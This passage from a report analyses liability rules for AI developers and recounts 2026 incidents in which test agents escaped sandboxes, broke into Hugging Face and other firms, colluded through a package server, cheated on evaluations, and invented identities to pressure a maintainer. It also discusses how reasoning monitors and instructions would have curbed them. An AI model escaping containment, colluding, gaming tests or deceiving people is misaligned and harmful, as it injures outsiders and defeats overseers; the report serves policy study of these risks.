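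### Losses too small to sue over

A victim will usually sue only if the expected payment is greater than the cost of suing. In one of Shavell's examples, a $1 precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 loss from 100% to 1%, but suing would cost the victim $200. The victim wouldn't sue, so the injurer wouldn't take the precaution, and society would lose $100. If the victim were certain to sue anyway, the injurer would take the precaution, and the expected total cost would be $4, including the 1% chance of a lawsuit.

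Small losses can prevent lawsuits just as they prevent bargaining. If 4,000 organisations shared the $40 million loss equally, each would lose $10,000, and many might decide that a lawsuit wasn't worth the trouble. If none sued, liability would give the developer no extra reason to be careful.

Victims can sue together, but someone still has to measure each victim's loss. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs at least a dollar to run for every dollar victims receive. A public fine may be a cheaper deterrent. Quadruple damages would make more victims willing to sue, but if many did, the developer would pay more than the harm it caused.

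### Victims who could have protected themselves

Full compensation can weaken victims' reasons to protect themselves. Suppose a platform would suffer the whole $40 million outside loss, but could halve it by spending $100,000 to find and cancel passwords that its staff have accidentally left in public files. If the chance of an incident is 2%, the spending reduces the platform's expected loss by $400,000. But if the developer must pay for all the harm, the platform gains nothing from the effort.

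Courts can deal with this by refusing to compensate victims who were careless themselves, a defence called contributory negligence. The platform would then face an expected loss of $800,000 if it left the passwords exposed, so it would pay to cancel them. Under comparative negligence, a careless victim and a careless injurer share the loss.

These defences influence how carefully victims behave, but not how much they expose themselves to risk. If the developer will pay for any leak, a platform that takes reasonable care still has no reason to reduce the amount of sensitive data it keeps online. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the harm and on how much care each side took can get both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the full loss. Both could bear it if injurers paid the state and victims received nothing.

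Making developers pay for all the harm from their AI tests would probably do little to reduce victims' precautions. Criminals can also find a password in a public file, and they rarely compensate anyone, so most platforms would still have good reason to cancel the password.

### The argument over internet providers

A similar debate about computer worms and viruses began more than twenty years ago. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, argued that internet providers should bear some responsibility for malicious code that their subscribers create or spread. The people who write such code are hard to find and usually can't pay for the damage. Providers control the point where the code enters the public network, so they can help stop it and identify its source. The paper left open whether the rule should be negligence or strict liability.

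Lichtman and Posner expected two main objections to making internet providers liable. One was that providers would overreact by dropping any subscriber who looked risky, because they gain little from serving each one. Lichtman and Posner accepted that this could be harmful, since other people benefit when someone is online, but they preferred to subsidise internet access and keep the liability. They compared providers to restaurants, which also bring business to their neighbours, yet nobody suggests that cities should stop enforcing the health code to keep restaurants open.

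The other objection was that subscribers would take fewer precautions, such as installing antivirus software. Lichtman and Posner replied that pedestrians can also protect themselves, but drivers are liable for hitting them. Courts can reduce the damages when the victim was careless. Lichtman's funders included Verizon, an internet provider that the proposal might have hurt, and Microsoft, which might have welcomed more responsibility for providers.

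*Foundations for Platform Liability* makes a more recent case against broad immunity for online platforms, arguing that they can profit from tolerating bad actors and that automated monitoring has made it feasible to prevent some of the harm. American courts have been less receptive. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an internet provider wasn't liable for its users' illegal downloads (Root 2026, *Unanimous Supreme Court Says Internet Service Provider Not Liable*), though the case concerned copyright, not security.

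In AI testing, the closest equivalent to an internet provider may be the cloud company that rents out the computers a sandbox runs on. The case for making it liable is weaker than for an internet provider, because a large developer is much easier to identify than the author of a worm and much more able to pay. A cloud company also can't easily tell a properly contained hacking test from a badly contained one, and might respond to liability by refusing both.

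### Damages for uninsurable risks

Even the richest developer couldn't compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that compensation would be impossible. He proposes that courts charge developers for this risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for.

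For example, if one escape in every thousand led to a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the catastrophic risk would add an average of $100 million to the cost of each escape. Weil's approach would add about this amount to the damages in ordinary incidents. In the basic example, the developer would have $150 million at stake instead of $50 million. It would spend $3.40 million on containment, and the chance of an incident would fall from 2% to 0.7%. As with the damage multiplier, the developer pays more in the cases that reach court to make up for those where it can't pay.

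The size of the award depends on a probability that nobody has been able to measure. If one escape in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, the right addition would be $10 million. If one in 100 did, it would be $1 billion, which many firms couldn't pay. The version of the framework that Weil presented in 2026 therefore combines punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

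Developers might also respond by preventing the small incidents that lead to punitive damages while doing little to prevent catastrophes. For example, a developer could block its agents from the one package registry they kept disrupting but leave the rest of the internet open. This would remove useful warnings without removing the larger danger. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Disrupting the registry might then lead to little or no punitive damages, while a failure of the whole sandbox could lead to large ones. A court would need detailed technical evidence to distinguish the two cases.

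Other critics doubt that liability should be so central. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main policy problem, which is that developers don't pay for the risks they impose on others. In his own summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says most objections come from people who doubt either that AI poses catastrophic risks or that the proposal could win political support.

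### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

Governments can also require precautions before any harm occurs. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine which approach works better:

- Liability has the advantage when the firms know more about the risks than a regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- Regulation has the advantage when firms couldn't pay for the harm.
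- It also has the advantage when victims are unlikely to sue.
- Administrative costs often favour liability, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check firms that never cause one.

In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, firms differ in how much harm they could cause, from $10,000 to $100,000. The regulator can't tell them apart, so it has to set the same standard for all. If it relied on regulation alone, it would require each firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows how the best policy changes with the firms' assets and the chance that a victim sues.

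| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better policy if used alone | Best required spending if combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, combining regulation and liability is better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard because liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed it. In the third case, liability is so weak that no firm does more than the regulator requires, so adding it to regulation makes no difference.

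For AI testing, some of these factors favour liability and others favour rules. Developers know much more than regulators about their models and about what makes a test realistic, so detailed rules could easily be wrong or out of date. But a regulator needs little technical knowledge to require some precautions, such as checking whether a supposedly isolated network can reach the internet. The difficulty of tracing harm and the cost of suing over small losses also favour rules. A low minimum standard combined with liability would fit Shavell's model, as long as victims sued often enough for liability to affect developers' decisions.

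Requiring developers to report every escape could make liability more effective, because more victims would know whom to sue. In the example, if this rule let outsiders recover three quarters of their losses instead of a quarter, the developer would increase its spending under strict liability from $1.39 million to $2.08 million, and the chance of an incident would fall from 5% to 2.5%. A regulator would not have to decide how the developer should contain its tests.

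## Case reports: tests that reached outside systems

Between July and October 2026, four AI developers and a British government institute disclosed tests in which AI agents had broken into outsiders' computers or interfered with strangers in other ways. Their reports describe in some detail what the agents reached and how long the victims waited to be told, but include very few monetary figures.

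### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software weakness. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, and the other was a research model that it never meant to release. On July 8, some agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet through the internal package server.

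Many agents had received impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through the package server, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

The break-in began on Saturday, July 11. The agents used login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and flaws in how the platform processes datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access on several clusters of machines. By Monday, July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they had run commands on 41 production machines that process datasets. They had also copied four private code repositories and collected credentials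 for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live product.

The attack affected customers' data less. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks. The agents also read some technical records of search queries.

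The agent seems to have avoided breaking anything. Fortune (2026) reported that it ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that simulates the result without carrying it out. Hugging Face's costs therefore probably came mostly from investigating the incident and making its systems trustworthy again.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent in a training run leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On the same day, other agents used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to set up a relay on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but its agents were already using strangers' accounts more than six weeks before it.

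On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other machines. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

A week later, the agents overloaded the package server and it went down. Engineers investigating on July 5 discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw they had found. The people leading the response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and a new way to exchange messages.

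In its August account of the incident, OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led it to act sooner. Stopping the test on June 27 would have caused OpenAI little more than a delay, but it might not have been enough, since the agents recovered so quickly from the shutdown in July. Suspending all such tests until someone had explained the internet access in May would have been more likely to work, but would also have held up more research.

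### How Hugging Face found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It uses AI models to sort through security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the attack early in the week of July 13. The company disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alarm about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attackers had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI then realised that the attackers were its own agents, and said so publicly on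 July 21.

Nine days after the break-in began, Hugging Face learned who had attacked it. If it had relied on OpenAI to report the attack, it would not have known about it until July 20, and the agents might have had another week inside its systems.

### The repair work

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the machines they had controlled, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. Hugging Face says its teams worked around the clock. It also changed its alert system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the old system worked less well over the weekend of the attack.

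The investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Most of the actions failed, but finding the ones that worked required examining the failures too. The record starts on July 9, two days before the break-in, because much of it comes from an outside machine that the agents used as a base. The total therefore includes a lot of preparation, and is a better measure of the size of the investigation than of the damage.

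Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

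The refusals added to the burden of the incident, though apparently only slightly for Hugging Face, which had the staff and computers to run its own model. A smaller victim might have had to read the log by hand. OpenAI had switched off similar filters for its test, so in this case the safeguards hindered the victim but not the agents. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack, but did not conclude that commercial models should have no filters. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its models for defensive work.

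Some of the work fell on Hugging Face's users. The company recommended that they replace their access tokens, which let programs log in on a user's behalf, and check their accounts for unusual activity. Hugging Face has about 18 million individual users. If 1% of them spent ten minutes following this advice, it would have taken them 30,000 hours in total. Nobody has published a count of how many users followed it.

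### Other services the agents used

Reports differ on how many other services the agents reached, partly because they count different things. In a July 28 update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, wrote that the agents had "breached" all four services. OpenAI said only that the agents had got into individual accounts, and that it had seen no evidence of wider harm to the services.

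OpenAI's August technical report describes only two of these cases in detail. In one, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure. In the other, the agents stored files and stolen credentials in somebody's account on an unnamed storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. These cases appear to match two of the four accounts in the July update, one used as a relay and the other for storage. According to that update, the agents only read data from the remaining two accounts.

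These counts exclude the Hugging Face users whose credentials the agents used. On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.

The agents attacked a copy of JFrog's package server software that OpenAI ran on its own machines, and did not enter JFrog's systems. But JFrog had to check the flaws that OpenAI reported, write fixes and distribute them. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for the new version credit OpenAI staff for reporting eight vulnerabilities. Other organisations that use the software then had to install the update, though they also benefited from it, since a criminal might have found the same flaws and told nobody.

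### What the incident cost OpenAI

OpenAI's largest expense with a published estimate is the computing power for its investigation. By early August, its own AI agents had searched more than 7 billion log entries, using 3 million hours of processing time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Three experts told Forlini that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip. OpenAI may have postponed research to free up the chips instead of paying for more.

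The company also rebuilt the systems that its agents had taken over, and hired lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. On July 25, it stopped all work with the research model mainly responsible for the attack and with models derived from it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

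Delays may have cost more than the investigation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

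Not all of this is a loss from the incident. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it might have paused for Astra anyway. Under the containment model, the new monitoring is also spending on precautions rather than part of the developer's loss. OpenAI might have avoided some of that loss by buying the monitoring earlier.

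The damage to OpenAI's reputation is even harder to measure. Forlini expected the company's handling of the affair to affect its share price when it goes public, but she also found that many people praised its openness about what had happened. After Anthropic also paused some of its training, Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. A developer that responds well to an incident can evidently recover some of the reputation it lost, whether or not it compensates the victims.

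The pauses show that a developer can suffer substantial losses when its agents harm someone who isn't a customer, as the reputation argument predicts. But OpenAI came forward only after its victim had detected and announced the attack, and many victims could not have done that.

### The sale of Hugging Face

On September 3, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The price is poor evidence of how much the attack harmed Hugging Face.

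Nvidia had reasons to buy that were unrelated to the attack. Nusca (2026) explains in *It's official* that several of Nvidia's biggest customers are developing their own chips, and that the company sees open-weight models, many of which Hugging Face hosts, as a future source of revenue. Nvidia had invested in Hugging Face in 2023 and reportedly offered another $500 million in 2025, which Hugging Face turned down.

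Even a serious loss would be hard to detect in a price this large. A $50 million loss to Hugging Face from the attack, for example, would be about 0.4% of what Nvidia agreed to pay, and nobody knows what Nvidia would have offered without the attack. The price also doesn't include losses to anyone else, such as the users who had to replace their tokens.

According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, not as payment for the damage. The figure is therefore not a useful estimate of the damage's cost either.

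### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It began the search on July 23 and stopped all such tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on July 27 and published its report on July 30.

In all three cases, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise on a practice network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't need to find an unknown flaw to get out of the test environment.

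The exercise in the first incident featured an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the invented company's machines, found the real company online and attacked it. The model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. In a later assessment, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A company that loses records may need to restore them from a backup and work out whose they were, which is harder months later.

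In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the PyPI registry. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to look for malware. The scanner leaked the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get into one of the company's databases. Claude did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

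In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real. The company still had to clean up after the intrusion, and the owners of the other targets may have had to investigate unexplained traffic.

By the time Anthropic published its report, it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone told the victims. During that time they couldn't replace the stolen credentials or warn their own users, because they didn't know they needed to.

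In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident that the company's first search had missed. In January, at least six months earlier, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abandon its task. After finding it, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It says it has now notified everyone affected.

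Anthropic and the victims have been repairing the damage together, but none of them has published the cost. Anthropic also paid for the searches and, according to Nolan, paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security work too, but those moves started in April, three months before it discovered any of the incidents, so they can't simply be counted as a cost of the incidents.

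### The evaluation partner that Anthropic and Meta shared

The same evaluation partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. In its July report, Anthropic identified the partner as Irregular and blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies about whether the test machines could reach the internet. Neither company noticed the open connection until July. Anthropic says that either could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs more closely. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for live monitoring to have detected it too.

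On August 6, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test that Irregular ran and exploited a weakness in an outside service. Meta also blamed a configuration error. An Irregular spokesperson told Ortutay (2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*) that this was the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had reported the week before. Meta promised a report after its investigation, and did not initially name the victim or describe its losses. According to the headline of Constantin's article on Google's incident, one issue at one vendor affected four AI labs.

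These cases resemble Varian's weakest-link model, in which protection depends on whichever party makes the least effort. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but this gave no protection when the connection was open. Because developers shared Irregular as a partner, a mistake in its environment could expose outsiders to models from several of them. The shared environment should also have made the mistake easier to correct, since Irregular could fix it once for all its clients.

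There is some evidence that Anthropic had fewer problems with tests it hosted itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's review of recent evaluations of unreleased models run with its own sandbox software. Anthropic found several configuration errors that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside. The comparison is weak, because the tests Anthropic ran itself may have been easier to contain, and Irregular was not involved in the largest incident, at OpenAI.

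Anthropic has said it is approaching the repairs to its procedures as though it alone were responsible. This commitment does not settle how the two companies will divide any payments to victims.

### The UK institute's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident of its own on August 4. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a test based on a fictional hacking scenario and switched off the developers' filters. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

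In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented several online identities to press a real person to approve it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Stanciuc reports that no real-world harm resulted. That is probably true of the software, but anyone who read the messages and examined the code spent time doing so and may now be warier of contributions from strangers.

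AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but before the discovery the agents had engaged in what AISI called "sustained, potentially harmful activity". British taxpayers paid for both the test and the investigation. AISI has no product to sell, yet its test imposed costs on outsiders, so competition between developers can't be the only cause of the problem.

### Anthropic's October report

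On October 9, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

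In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably took very little of anyone's time. Fortune reported in October that the police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". A more convincing false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and they would have had no reason to suspect an AI test.

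### Who bore the costs

The table shows who initially bore each cost. Insurance payments or private settlements may since have moved some of these costs to others.

| Who | What they had to do or lost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Search its logs | $4–15 million in computing, as estimated by Forlini's experts |
| OpenAI | Supply free model access to outside investigators | About $400,000, by METR's estimate |
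| OpenAI | Rebuild systems, hire advisers, delay research, repair its reputation | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | Investigate, rebuild machines, replace credentials, inform users | Unknown |
| Hugging Face's users | Replace tokens and check accounts; five datasets accessed | Unknown |
| Modal's customer and the owners of other accounts | Regain control of the accounts and check for damage | Unknown |
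| JFrog and its customers | Write, distribute and install fixes | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Search its records, pause tests and training | Unknown |
| Organisations that Claude broke into | Investigate, replace credentials, restore deleted records | Unknown |
| PyPI and the owners of the 15 systems | Remove the package; check the systems that ran it | Unknown |
| Meta and Irregular | Investigate and correct the test environment | Unknown |
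| The service that Meta's model attacked | Investigate and repair | Unknown |
| AISI and the people its agents contacted | Investigate; deal with deceptive messages | Unknown |
| Philadelphia police | Process a false tip and respond to the disclosure | Unknown, probably small |

Both known amounts are costs to a developer. The invented example in the section on underinvestment assumed that an incident would cost the developer $10 million and outsiders $40 million. OpenAI's computing bill alone may have come close to the first figure, but no known amount can be compared with the second. The case reports show that outsiders bore costs, but not whether those costs exceeded the developer's.

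### How far to trust the reports

Developers wrote most of the reports and had reasons to present themselves well. OpenAI first stated, on July 21, that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alarm, but OpenAI left out how it had learned that the activity was connected to Hugging Face. The August report added the exchange about the cancelled credentials and the warnings that staff had missed since May.

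Anthropic also revised its July account, which had described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour, because Claude appeared to believe it was still in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the internet was real, and that it should not have relied so much on the models' stated beliefs. It published this correction voluntarily, which is a reason to trust its later account more than the first.

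Most of the victims are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the developers' descriptions against the victims' own accounts. Hugging Face is the main exception. Its timeline details what the agents did but doesn't give the cost of the response. The company also had its own interests, since it promotes open-weight models and was seeking help from OpenAI. Victims may also keep quiet about their losses to avoid alarming customers or weakening a legal claim.

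Even a well-informed victim sees only part of an incident. Hugging Face inferred from its own evidence that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning in OpenAI's records, found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days earlier and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring system.

That investigation had limits too. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents, which made mistakes, to read most of the records. Their remit excluded OpenAI's response and planned repair work. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omitted the exact instructions it had given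 the agents it was testing.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. METR's proposal focuses on why models misbehave. An investigation of costs would also need the victims' invoices and staff hours, which a developer doesn't have.

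The published cases are also an incomplete sample because they include only incidents that somebody found. Anthropic found its own cases after another company's announcement gave it a reason to look. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report, and its victims might still not know that anyone had broken in.

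## Counts and reruns: how often tests cause harm and what would have prevented it

Case reports describe tests that went wrong, so they can't show how often tests go wrong. Measuring that rate requires searching the records of many tests, including those where nothing happened. Anthropic has published the totals from two such searches.

### Two searches at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found that Claude had broken into outsiders' systems in six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so there were three separate incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. Counts this small depend heavily on chance, so any true rate between about 1 in 230,000 and 1 in 16,000 could plausibly have produced three incidents.

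The July search missed the fourth incident because Anthropic, wanting to publish quickly, had AI agents look for the relevant records, and the agents overlooked a set of runs. The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. According to Anthropic, the search found no other case as serious as the four already known, which involved seven harmful runs.

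Seven harmful runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. That rate is almost 3,000 times lower than July's, although the number of harmful runs went up. Most of the added transcripts probably came from tasks where a break-in was never likely.

### Runs with a way out

The chance that a run harms an outsider is the chance that it has a way onto the internet, multiplied by the chance that the agent does harm when it has one. The July rate combines the two. Anthropic says most of its hacking tests have no internet connection, but it has not published how many of the 141,006 runs had a working one. The six harmful runs would be 0.6% of the connected runs if there were 1,000 of them, and 6% if there were 100.

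Other evidence suggests that harm is common when agents can reach outside systems. In AISI's test with live internet access, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, so at most 16% of the runs included one. At OpenAI, more than half of the agents that exchanged messages through the package server went on to attack Hugging Face.

| What was counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs in Anthropic's July search | 141,006 evaluation runs | 6 (1 in 23,500) |
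| Harmful runs in Anthropic's wider search | 481 million transcripts | 7 (1 in 69 million) |
| Unauthorised actions in AISI's test with internet access | 122 runs | 19 |
| OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face | About 1,200 agents that exchanged messages | About 700 (58%) |

Agents also regularly break test rules. AISI measured how often models cheat in its hacking tests by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Across 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Cheating doesn't necessarily affect anyone outside the test, but if agents break the rules in roughly one run in ten, Anthropic's low rate of harm is probably due more to closed connections than to well-behaved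 agents.

A rate per run can also be misleading because runs influence one another. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. The experiments concerned cheating on tasks, not break-ins, but they suggest that a test environment could run for months without harm and then produce hundreds of harmful runs in a week.

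The chance of an incident in a whole round of testing is more useful than the chance per run for deciding how much to spend on containment. At one incident per 47,000 runs, a round of 10,000 runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one incident.

### Reruns on a simulated internet

Counts show how often tests caused harm with the precautions developers had in place. To estimate what other precautions would have achieved, developers have run similar tests again with changes.

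Anthropic simulated an internet and gave its models hacking exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic's definition of severe harm includes faking an identity and deceiving a person, as well as breaking into a third party's system, so the share of runs with a break-in may be lower than these figures.

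The figures probably overstate how often the models would do harm in an ordinary test. Another AI model managed the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model under test had said that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true. The simulation may also rank the models incorrectly. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, but it took a severely harmful action in only 22% of the simulated runs, less often than Opus 5.

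Anthropic also replayed parts of the real incidents and changed one detail at a time. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder of which systems were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the real company's site in about 69% of replays. This fell to 23% when Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

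Giving the model a way to abandon its task also helped. The research model in the third incident had started looking for other targets after its own went offline. When Anthropic replayed that moment with a command for abandoning an impossible task, the model used the command within four turns every time. In July, Anthropic had treated this model's eventual decision to stop its attack as a hopeful sign, but the model made the same decision in only 5.5% of replays.

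Clear instructions take almost no effort to write, and a larger experiment tested how well they work. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. This also made the test more accurate, because 37.1% of passes under the original instructions had involved cheating. But four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure, which may be more dangerous to outsiders.

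### What OpenAI's own safeguards would have done

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the ExploitGym test. It found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

Making each run 100 times less likely to cause an incident can reduce the chance of an incident across many runs by much less. If each of 1,000 independent runs has a 1% chance of causing an incident, at least one is almost certain. Reducing the chance per run to 0.01% still leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one. A test of raw ability also can't always use the settings of a released product.

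OpenAI was already using software to monitor models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI says the system it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the July version of the monitor would have done as well. While investigating the incident, OpenAI used what it learned to make the monitor better at recognising such behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alarm in June.

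The choice of tasks was part of the problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Leaving them out might have prevented much of the activity, but OpenAI would then not have learned whether a new model could solve tasks that earlier ones couldn't. Checking whether each task has a solution would make it possible to remove the impossible tasks and keep the hard ones.

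### Applying the Hand formula

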